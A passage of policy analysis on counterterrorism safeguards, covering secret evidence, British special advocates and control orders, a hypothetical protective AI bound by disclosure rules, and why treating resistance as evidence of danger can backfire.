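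### Secret evidence and known rules

Some of these safeguards conflict with the methods that catch real plotters. If four people attended a meeting and the police tell one of them what they know he said there, he may work out who the informer was. But if they tell him nothing, he cannot show that they have confused him with somebody else.

British courts have tried to solve this with "special advocates", lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue on the suspect's behalf. After that, they generally cannot discuss the case with him, so they may never hear an innocent explanation that only he could give. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that a suspect under a control order, an earlier form of these restrictions, must know enough about the allegations to answer them. If the government will not reveal that much, it has to lift the restrictions, and some of the people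 it releases may be dangerous.

A protective AI could follow a similar rule. It could use secret evidence to guard a target or to ask human investigators to look into a suspect, but it could not restrict the suspect for more than a few days unless he knew the substance of the case against him. This would protect informers better than full disclosure, but the system would sometimes have to leave a suspect alone because the only evidence against him came from a source it could not reveal.

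If the police don't treat resistance as evidence of danger, a plotter who knows this can refuse to hand over his phone without raising his estimated danger. The police lose little evidence by ignoring his refusal. Even if every hostile person resisted, resistance would raise the estimate only from 1% to 3.3% as long as 30% of harmless people resisted too. The police lose more by not seeing what is on the phone, but they can limit that loss by asking a judge for a warrant based on the original evidence.

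Militant groups can also exploit the practice of counting resistance as evidence of danger. Dugan and Chenoweth think terrorist groups probably provoke repression on purpose, because it stops their supporters from trusting the government. If a police force treats every angry crowd as proof that a district is dangerous, a group that wants recruits can provoke raids by starting a riot.
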